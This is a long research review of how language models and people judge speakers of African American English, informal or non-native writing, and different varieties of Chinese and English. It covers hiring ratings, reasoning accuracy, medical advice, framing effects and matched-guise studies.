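Results from garbled text don't show whether models penalise a dialect or only an informal style (register). Most of the paired tests can't separate the two either. Online workers wrote the SAE versions of the 2,019 tweets, and in one published example they changed the grammar and also replaced "cus" with "because". Speakers of many varieties of English type "cus", so the rewrite changed the tweet's formality as well as its dialect.

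*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), a small replication of Hofmann and colleagues' study, includes some sentence pairs that differ in more than dialect. One pair matches "I am exhausted after working all day" with "I be tired as hell after workin all day". The use of "be" is a feature of AAE, but speakers of any dialect can use or avoid "as hell". When asked whether each writer was a janitor or a software engineer, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE sentences and 8 of the 15 SAE sentences. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on this question. With so few sentences, a handful of pairs like this one could account for much of Claude's result.

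Informal language alone can lower a score. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, told to ignore style, graded them from 1 to 10.

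For essays, Llama 3.3 took off an average of 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar errors. Qwen 2.5 took off 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30. Both models took off at least three times as much for informality as for grammar errors. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant, a deduction of 0.40 by Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that models are steadier on factual questions than on evaluative ones. Some of the essay penalty may be legitimate, because an argument can lose precision when someone rewrites it in slang. The study has only one human score per question, so it does not show whether people would have graded the versions differently.

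Part of the measured bias against AAE is therefore probably a penalty for informality. Informality is unlikely to explain all of it, because single grammatical features of AAE also strengthened the stereotypes. Adding a third version of each tweet, in informal SAE, would help separate the two effects. Comparing it with the formal SAE version would isolate the effect of informality, and comparing it with the AAE version would isolate the effect of dialect. Even a penalty for informality could disadvantage AAE speakers if they more often write to employers or teachers in a style that the model treats as informal.

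### Rating people side by side

An employer who uses a model to shortlist applicants may ask it to compare them directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether direct comparison changes the bias. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated each tweet alone in one condition and saw both tweets in a pair together in the other.

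The researchers summarised the ratings with Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference. If D is the SAE tweet's rating minus the AAE tweet's rating, then

d = mean of D / standard deviation of D.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets alone, they rated SAE tweets higher for articulateness, with a d of 0.59 to 0.69. For determination, d was below 0.2 in all three models.

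When the tweets appeared side by side, DeepSeek-V3's values of d rose by an average of 52%, and d was above 0.5 on 11 of the 12 traits, up from 8. The differences also grew on most traits for the other two models. However, other versions of Llama showed smaller side-by-side effects than Llama 3.1 8B, so the increase may not occur in every model.

A direct comparison probably has this effect because the two tweets mean the same thing, so the model has little except dialect on which to judge them differently. Real applicants also differ in experience and in what they write about. A side-by-side test with identical content is a sensitive way to detect bias, but it may exaggerate how much dialect matters in an actual shortlist.

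Cohen's d can also miss a difference. Here are three invented pairs of ratings for intelligence:

| Pair | SAE rating | AAE rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The mean difference is 0, so d is 0, even though changing the dialect moved two of the three ratings by two points. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also report the counterfactual fairness gap, the average size of the difference regardless of its direction. In this example it is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33 points. The value of d shows whether AAE writers are worse off on average, but an individual writer may care more about the gap, because it shows how much the model's rating of them could depend on dialect.

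The gap can never be negative, so random variation increases it. If a model sometimes rates the same tweet 3 and sometimes 4, the gap will be above zero even when the model has no preference between dialects. Kondapally and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for each rating five times and taking the most common answer. But rewording a text within one dialect can also change a model's rating, so a fairer baseline would be the gap between two SAE versions of the same tweet.

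A large d does not necessarily mean a large difference either, because a small difference can produce a high value if it hardly varies. In Jadhav and colleagues' essays, Qwen's penalty of 0.90 points for non-native phrasing had a d of 2.92, while its larger penalty of 1.20 points for informal language had a d of 2.29. More consistent ratings could explain part of DeepSeek-V3's 52% increase, but probably not all of it, because its counterfactual fairness gaps also grew.

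### Does naming the dialect help?

Hofmann and colleagues found much less bias when they named a group than when they used its dialect. Later studies often found the reverse. In Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test, telling the model which tweet was in AAE and which was in SAE increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, but when the models rated each tweet alone, labels reduced d for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Bui and colleagues replaced the German texts with descriptions such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect", which usually increased the bias. In their decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons between naming and using a dialect differed significantly, and in 88% of those the name produced more bias.

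These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race in the prompt ("Black" or "White"), while the later studies named a dialect. Developers have trained models not to make hostile remarks about racial groups, but that training may not extend to speakers of Bavarian or AAE. Kondapally and colleagues also kept the tweet in the prompt when they added the label, so the models could respond to both. Testing "Black" and "AAE" as labels on the same tweets would test this explanation.

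### Newer models and hiring

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which covered 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 15 short personal introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in SAE and AAE. Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a fixed list of nine features. This gives more control than free translation, but the list includes "ain't" and "-in'" for "-ing", which are also common in other informal speech. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer.

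| Question | Change in share of yeses, AAE minus SAE | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

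Törnberg argues that the penalty on tone has no linguistic basis. That is true of the grammar, but "professional tone" concerns wording, and many employers use the phrase to mean Standard American English. A model that answers no when asked whether the tone is professional may be correctly describing an unfair convention. The answers about intelligence and hireability are stronger evidence of bias, because the two versions of an introduction give the same facts about the person.

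In the same study, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by an average of 3 points, though the difference was not statistically significant for any single model. An audit that only changed the names on applications would find no discrimination against Black applicants in these models, even though AAE lowered the same rating by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected for names because a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" is easy to notice. This agrees with Hofmann and colleagues' explanation of human feedback, but neither study had access to the training.

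Two features of the design may have enlarged the dialect effect. The models saw ten texts at a time, randomly mixed from both dialects, much like the side-by-side condition that increased bias in Kondapally and colleagues' study. The introductions also contained almost nothing relevant to a job. One text in the names test says only that the person enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. A model given a full CV would have less reason to rely on grammar. Törnberg ran the tests between January and March 2026, so they do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

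### From ratings to decisions

Research on speech suggests that a model's ratings of people's traits may be a poor guide to its decisions about them. *VIBE* (2026), a test of models that listen to audio, found that the effect of a speaker's accent depended on the task. On one collection of recordings, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. Hiring was the task with the least accent bias, so measuring only the advice would have overestimated the bias in hiring. The effect in hiring may still matter. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

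Interview transcripts are closer to real hiring than tweets but harder to interpret. *Invisible Filters* (2025) had a language model act as a recruiter and score transcripts without names or places. Indian candidates scored lower than British ones on all four job-related measures. The two groups gave different answers, so the gap could come from their language, from what they said or from both. A matched-guise test avoids this problem by keeping the content the same across dialects, but it doesn't use real job interviews.

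The best evidence would be the outcomes of real applications and the applicants' own writing. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the outcomes of 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants were for positions in which the algorithm put Black applicants at a disadvantage by the standards of US employment law. Earlier work pooled all positions and found little sign of this. The analysis compares applicants by race, so it can't show whether dialect played a part. Companies rarely share such data, and Bommasani and colleagues describe themselves as the only independent group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale.

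## Do people get worse or different answers in some dialects and languages?

Even when a chatbot isn't judging anyone, someone who asks it about a maths problem or a rash may get a worse answer because of how they write, or different advice that is not clearly better or worse. Researchers can measure quality fairly easily by using questions with known answers. Differences in content are harder to assess, because a different answer sometimes suits the reader.

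### Reasoning problems in African American English

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful test of answer quality. It uses ReDial, a set of 1,216 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each with an SAE and an AAE version. Thirteen hired AAE speakers rewrote problems from seven existing benchmarks, and other AAE speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural. People who did not speak AAE then checked, with help from GPT-4o, that the new versions kept every number and condition.

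On average, 13 models solved 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for every model except a small Llama model. GPT-4o had the largest drop when it answered directly, from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four-fifths of that came from the planning problems, where it solved 78% in SAE and 31% in AAE. When told to reason step by step, it solved 76% of the planning problems in SAE and 66% in AAE, and its overall gap shrank to about 4 points. But the same instruction widened the older GPT-4's gap from 6.7 points to 11.5, so it doesn't reliably reduce the gap.

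Some errors were plain misreadings. When one AAE version began "you gon' write a python function, python_function", GPT-4o took this as a general statement instead of an instruction to give the function that name. Other cases are less clear, such as an AAE version that replaced "encode the answer" in the SAE problem with "wrap it up". Lin and colleagues regard such phrases as part of how AAE speakers converse, which is why they wanted people to do the rewriting. But "wrap it up" is also less precise, and a model could fail for that reason. Asking AAE speakers to solve both versions would show how much harder the rewriting made the problems.

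Unfamiliar text in general doesn't seem to explain the gap. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE problems until they were as hard for models to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models still did better on the misspelt problems than on the AAE ones. Using a program to apply AAE grammar rules also lowered scores, but by less than human rewriting did.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used such a program to produce six varieties of English and tested three models on simpler questions. GPT-4o-mini answered 87.7% of yes/no questions correctly in SAE, 85.8% in AAE and 84.6% in Singaporean English. On school science questions, its accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points in AAE and 1.6 in Singaporean English.

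Their headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, is much larger because it counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. On those questions, a score can only go down. The small model Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on a broad knowledge test in both SAE and Singaporean English. Of the questions it got right in SAE, it got only 78.4% right in Singaporean English, an apparent loss of 21.6 points. Since its overall score didn't change, it must have gained about as many right answers as it lost, as models often do when someone rewords a question within one dialect.

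Pan and colleagues identified three grammatical features that each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions they applied to: "y'all" for "you", leaving out "is" before a noun, and "it" where SAE has "there". Training models on a few such features might help speakers of several dialects at once. But any rewording makes some right answers wrong, so here too, part of each feature's share may have little to do with dialect.

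### Newer models

The models in ReDial's first test date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test on eight newer or updated models, including GPT-5.5. Yang converted the problems to multiple-choice questions and fixed several faulty ones, such as a request for "the nth number in the newman conway python_function", where an automatic replacement had overwritten the word "sequence".

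Every model scored between 1.5 and 5.7 points lower in AAE, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows some results from both studies as percentages of correct answers. Scores are not directly comparable between the studies because of the changes to the problems.

| Study | Model | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o, answering directly | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 86.5 | 81.0 |
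| Lin and colleagues | o1, which reasons before answering | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Yang | GPT-5.5, answering directly | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| Yang | GPT-5.5, step by step | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Yang | Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 55.9 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.5's share of wrong answers rose by about 3 points, from 8.9% in SAE to 12.0% in AAE. A student who relied on it for homework in AAE would get about a third more wrong answers than an SAE speaker.

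### Where does the gap come from?

Yang looked for the cause at each stage of a model's work, first checking whether the paired texts mean the same thing. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, and a score of 1 means they point the same way. SAE texts and their program-generated dialect versions scored above 0.98, and human-written AAE tweets and their SAE versions scored 0.92. Pairs of unrelated texts averaged 0.41.

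These scores make large differences in meaning within the pairs unlikely, but small ones can matter in a reasoning problem. Tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random still had a similarity of about 0.95, higher than the AAE versions. A text can therefore score highly despite an error as small as one wrong digit, which can change the answer to an arithmetic problem. Yang also ran this check on tweets and conversational texts, not on the ReDial problems, so it can't show that those pairs are exactly equivalent.

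Another possible cause was the tokenizer, which divides text into the chunks, called tokens, that a model reads. It usually keeps common strings of letters together. "Building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" is split into "build", "in" and the apostrophe. AAE tweets needed slightly more tokens per word than their SAE versions, by 0.07 on average.

Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE in Yang's tests, yet it had the largest losses of all six varieties on Pan and colleagues' yes/no and science questions. Both studies used the same program to produce the dialect. These results are evidence against the idea that longer token sequences cause the errors.

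Yang then made nine models read every problem one character at a time, so "building" and "buildin'" were both split into single characters. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way words are split when a model reads them is therefore not enough to explain the gap. It could still have contributed during training, when the models learned from text split in the usual way.

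A simple classifier could also identify the dialect of a text from the internal state of a model that had just processed it. Its accuracy was at least 99% when the text was split into normal tokens and at least 86% when it was split into single characters. A model has to detect a user's dialect to reply in it, so this is not a fault in itself.

The most striking result concerns training. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts each token from the tokens before it:

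ℓ = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, showing how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training uses these numbers to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. If two texts have gradients that point in similar directions, training on either would change the model in similar ways.

Yang found that gradients were less similar between an SAE problem and its AAE version than between two unrelated SAE problems, with average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.57. The loss was also about 0.56 higher for AAE, which means the models typically gave the next token in AAE a little over half the probability they gave the next token in SAE (e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57).

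Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text. The gradients are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the loss depends on predicting the exact words. A model that understood both dialects perfectly would still need to learn different things to predict "gon'" and "going to". In Yang's own comparisons, lower gradient similarity also did not reliably mean more errors. Capitalising letters at random gave a similarity of 0.34, and deleting 15% of the characters gave 0.36, almost the same as AAE. But such changes lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for AAE. Pairs with less similar gradients were also no more likely to produce a wrong answer.

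The higher loss suggests that models have seen less text like the AAE problems, which could well lead to errors. But Yang trained no models, so the experiments can't show when the gap arises or what causes it. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of AAE and compare their gaps.

### Typing errors and tone in medical questions

A patient's writing style can affect the medical advice they get from AI models. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered each of 208 patient cases, most of them posts from a Reddit forum, in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. The changes included typing errors, extra spaces, hedged language and a more dramatic or "colourful" tone. The researchers then noted whether four models, including GPT-4, advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have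 a test or referral.

Models sometimes change their advice when someone repeats the same question, so the researchers subtracted that rate. Advice on managing at home changed in an extra 6.4% of cases with added spaces, 7.0% with typing errors, 9.8% with hedging and 12.9% with a colourful tone.

The figures for spaces and typing errors are the clearest evidence of a fault, because those changes add no information. Hedging can add information, since a patient who writes "I think I may have a fever" gives weaker evidence of a fever than one who writes "I have a fever". The colourful versions may also have added new details, because a language model wrote them and they were 17 or 18 words longer on average.

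After most of the changes, the models told more patients to manage at home, including some whom doctors thought needed care. Typing errors had no significant effect of this kind. Overall accuracy did not change, so the models must also have got some cases right that they had previously got wrong.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians in 91.7% of decisions. Rewriting the cases in a colourful tone lowered agreement by 10.1 percentage points.

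Because the rewriting might have changed the medical facts, the researchers also looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on these cases and a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3. The physicians' average moved by 0.8 points. This comparison favours the physicians, because the researchers had already removed the cases where the majority recommendation changed, but it is still reasonable to expect a model to keep its advice the same where most physicians do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also reports that models changed treatment advice more than clinicians did when a patient's gender or style changed.

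The two Gourabathina studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, a change of style tended to reduce the care that models recommended. In the second, most models already recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and a change of style often increased it. The studies used different models and different sets of medical judgements, so a patient can't easily predict whether their style will lead a model to recommend more care or less.

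These results are only indirect evidence about people who write English as a second language. Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces partly to represent these writers, but fluent speakers make typing errors too, and second-language writers may spell perfectly but choose unusual prepositions. The grading experiment described earlier did include phrasing typical of non-native speakers, but it measured the scores their writing receives, which may be a poor guide to the quality of the answers they get.

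### The same question in Chinese and English

Researchers who ask a model the same question in two languages often get answers that differ in content but can't be scored as right or wrong. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT, and repeated them with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The answers in Chinese put more weight on the group and on context, while those in English emphasized the individual and formal logic.

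MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* reports that when the researchers asked GPT for advice on an insurance slogan, it leaned towards "Your future, your peace of mind" when asked in English and "Your family's future, your promise" when asked in Chinese. Telling the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person also moved their answers towards the Chinese pattern.

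Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They point out that the original study used only two models and 4 to 12 questions per task. They tested eight newer models with at least 30 questions in each of four main experiments, and no experiment showed an overall effect of language. They conclude that the original results depended on the particular models and tasks used.

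Sun and Wang found a statistically significant language effect in seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment. Chance alone would produce one or two, so their results don't show that language makes no difference. But the effects did not form a consistent cultural pattern, which counts against Lu and colleagues' interpretation. Sun and Wang also had to write their own questions, because the original ones were not public, and they made the models give reasons for their answers. In one experiment they told the models to answer as "an average Chinese person" in both languages. According to Lu and colleagues, that instruction moves English answers towards Chinese ones, so it would hide the effect that Sun and Wang were testing for.

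Translation can also create a false language effect. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared how seven models rated humans and AI on a set of qualities. For two qualities, productivity and emotional perceptiveness, the ratings of humans and AI differed significantly in English but not in Chinese. A later check found that the Chinese terms for exactly these two differed in meaning from the English ones. The term for productivity stressed efficiency over output, and the term for emotional perceptiveness meant being considerate of people more than being sensitive to their emotions.

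*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* separates language from culture more clearly. The study showed GPT-4o a message from a friend who might be depressed, and varied both the language of the message and whether the people involved lived in China or the United States. The model's average rating of how likely it was to recommend a therapist was 81.2 when the message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. The country had no significant effect on this rating, though a difference between countries might have been defensible, for example if therapists are harder to find in one of them.

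Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers to political questions that were more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. One possible reason, for which a study in *Nature* found evidence, is that Chinese-language training data includes state-controlled media. When a question is about what happened at a particular event, the right answer is the same in every language, so if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

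### When should the answer differ?

A model should sometimes give different answers in different varieties of a language. People in mainland China write simplified characters and call a computer mouse *shubiao*, while people in Taiwan write traditional characters and call it *huashu*. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to name 110 items from their definitions, once in each script. Each item has different names in the two places, and the correct answer was the word that readers of that script would use.

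Ten of the 11 models were right more often in simplified Chinese than in traditional. All 11 were more likely to use the other region's word when the question was in traditional characters, so a Taiwanese student would often have got the mainland term. Some errors were unrelated to regional vocabulary. Given the definition of a pineapple, the Chinese model Qwen-1.5 answered correctly in simplified characters but said "papaya" in traditional ones.

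Lyu and colleagues also asked the models to pick an employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names. The models had no other information, so any regional preference was a fault. Most favoured the Taiwanese names, the opposite of what a general preference for the mainland would produce. The researchers trace this partly to particular characters in the names and to how tokenizers divide the two scripts. A developer who saw only the vocabulary results and tried to correct a "mainland bias" could make the hiring results worse.

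The right answer can also depend on facts about the user that their language only hints at. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a shopping assistant to buy "red pants". An American wants trousers, while a British customer wants underwear. A model that gives both the same reply will get one order wrong, so it has to work out which variety of English the customer speaks.

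Of the 17 models that Oh and colleagues tested, the best identified the right variety of English only about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% for Canadian English. The models often labelled Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. If a wrong guess would have serious consequences, the assistant would do better to ask the customer what they mean.

Language is an even weaker guide to where someone is or what they need. Readers in both Hong Kong and Taiwan use traditional characters, and a person who asks about tenants' rights in Chinese may live in Toronto. The insurance slogan should suit the company's customers, whatever language the manager uses. A manager in Shanghai who asks in English could get a slogan chosen for Americans, and would have no way of knowing that asking in Chinese would have led to different advice.

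A model can reply in the user's variety of English without copying all its features. Oh and colleagues asked native linguists and other speakers of nine varieties which grammatical features a model should use in its own replies. For some varieties, they rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard database. All of them agreed, for instance, that a chatbot should not say "I am, like, really tired", although people often do. They still wanted a model to understand such features when users wrote them.

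## How do wording and accent affect human judgements?

Psychologists were measuring how people react to wording and accent decades before anyone could test a chatbot. Some of the effects they found are large, and a few occur because listeners misunderstand a speaker rather than because they dislike how the speaker talks.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing experiment. Students read that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, then chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group saw the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other saw them described as deaths.

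| Version | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% of 152 students |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% of 155 students |

The two versions describe the same outcomes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 600 − 200 = 400 die, so the certain programmes match. The risky programmes match too, because saving all 600 means nobody dies, and the probabilities don't change. On average the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, as many as the certain programme. A student could reasonably prefer either programme, since disliking risk is a matter of taste, but should prefer the same one in both versions.

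Each student read only one version, so nobody openly contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of the students (72% − 22%) would have chosen the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. The wording sets the starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives a value of −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600/3 ≈ 8.2, so people choose the certain programme. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400 = −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about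 −16.3, so people choose the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and makes losses count for more than gains.

In another of their experiments, the framing led people to choose a worse result. Each of 150 people made two choices about money. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Yet 73% of people picked the popular pair and 3% picked the better one. When another 86 people saw the combined totals, all of them chose the better pair, so in this case changing the description corrected an error.

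### Later replications

The disease problem has replicated well, though with a smaller effect than in the original study. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave it to 6,271 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States, and found a Cohen's d of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. If people split about evenly between the two programmes overall, a d of 0.60 means a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 50 in the original. The difference was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and its size varied between samples no more than expected by chance.

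Part of the effect may come from a flaw in the descriptions. The description of the certain programme mentions only the people who live or only those who die, while that of the risky programme covers every outcome. A reader could therefore take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, covers a 2024 study of this mismatch by DeKay and Dou and a larger 2026 experiment by DeKay with 1,697 people. In the 2026 experiment, the framing effect persisted even when both options had complete, matching descriptions, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

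In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) tested whether people would choose more carefully when the disease was real. In autumn 2020, 1,000 Americans chose between two ways of loosening COVID restrictions. The gap between the two framings was only about 5 points and not statistically significant. This result is an exception, since most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that Gaines collected were at least as large as the one from Klein and colleagues. The study's wording may have narrowed the gap, because "200 of those 600 people" makes the number of deaths easier to work out. Concern about the disease probably didn't narrow it, because the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, though that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

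A third group in Gaines's experiment read both descriptions together and chose the certain option more often than either of the other two groups. Researchers therefore can't assume that giving people both framings reveals an undistorted preference.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Opinion polls show similar effects with much simpler sentences. In 1941 Rugg asked Americans about speeches against democracy. When asked whether the country should allow them, 62% said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Both answers express opposition to the speeches, so changing the verb from "allow" to "forbid" lowered measured opposition by 16 points.

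Researchers have commonly attributed the asymmetry between "forbid" and "allow" to the verbs' extreme connotations, according to *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010). The experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* suggest that people hold similar attitudes whichever verb they read, but convert them into answers differently. Suppose opposition to the speeches runs from 0 to 10, and people say no to "allow" if theirs is above 5 but say yes to "forbid" only if it is above 6. Someone at 5.5 would answer no to both questions, and so would count as opposed to the speeches on the "allow" question but not on the "forbid" question.

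The paper concludes that both questions are equally valid, so neither 62% nor 46% is the unbiased figure. But a pollster who asked about allowing the speeches one year and forbidding them the next, then compared the results, could report a sharp fall in opposition even if nobody had changed their mind.

Klein and colleagues also repeated Rugg's questions and report a d of 1.96, about three times the d they give for Rugg's original. This implies a suspiciously large gap of around 70 points. They may have compared the yeses to one question with the yeses to the other. Yes to "allow" and yes to "forbid" express opposite opinions, so this comparison would produce a huge gap in a population that mostly favours free speech, even if the verb made no difference.

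Wording can also affect what people report about their own behaviour. In another of their replications, people reported their daily television viewing on one of two scales. The first ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the second from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours on the first scale, and the effect (d = 0.49) was almost the same size as in the original 1985 study. People seem to infer from the options how much viewing is normal and place themselves accordingly. Unlike the question about speeches, this one has a true answer, so at least one scale must be producing wrong reports, and a meter on the television could show which.

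### One caller, three dialects

Most matched-guise studies collect ratings on a questionnaire, but *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) measured a real decision. Baugh, who grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, could speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans. He phoned landlords around San Francisco who had advertised flats, calling each one in all three varieties. He varied the order of the calls, left at least 30 minutes between them, and began each with the same sentence. He gave a different name and phone number for each variety.

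| Area | White share of population | Appointments, SAE | Appointments, AAE | Appointments, Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside | 94.7% | 70.1% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 63.1% | 48.3% | 31.9% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 58.3% |
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 61.9% |

In Woodside, the same man asking about the same flats got an appointment 70% of the time when he spoke Standard American English (SAE) and 29% of the time when he spoke African American English (AAE). In East Palo Alto, he got appointments more often in AAE, by 22 percentage points. Across all five areas combined, the rates were 67% for SAE and 60% for AAE, a modest gap that hides both the large difference in Woodside and the reversal in East Palo Alto. Pooled figures also hid differences in research on hiring algorithms.

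Comparing success rates between dialects gives much stronger evidence than comparing each rate with 50%, which Purnell and colleagues treat as the rate expected by chance. The 50% baseline means little because a fair landlord has no reason to say yes exactly half the time.

Baugh may have exaggerated the accents. The researchers played recordings of his three guises and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who chose each speaker's ethnicity and sex from six combinations. The students identified each of Baugh's guises correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. This shows that the guises were recognisable but doesn't rule out exaggeration, since a caricature would be recognisable too. Baugh also knew the purpose of the calls and could have unintentionally sounded less eager in some of them.

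The landlords had little trouble understanding what the caller wanted. They may have disliked the dialects themselves or used them to guess his race. They could have guessed early in the call, because listeners in a further experiment could identify the dialect from the word "hello".

### Misunderstanding in court

Misunderstanding matters much more in a courtroom, where the court reporter's transcript becomes the official record. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how accurately Philadelphia court reporters transcribe AAE. According to Vice, 27 certified reporters transcribed 83 everyday sentences recorded by nine native speakers. Certification requires 95% or 98% accuracy, depending on the organisation, but the reporters averaged 82.9%. Certification tests use SAE and a lot of legal and medical vocabulary, so the 95% standard is not an exact baseline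 for everyday speech.

Language Magazine reports that 59.5% of the transcribed sentences were accurate and 11% made no sense. If the reporters got each word right 82.9% of the time and their errors fell at random, they would transcribe only about 32% of six-word sentences perfectly (0.829⁶ ≈ 0.32). Their errors were therefore probably concentrated in certain sentences, which fits the researchers' explanation that the errors came from AAE's grammar and sounds and from the separate accents that have developed in a segregated city.

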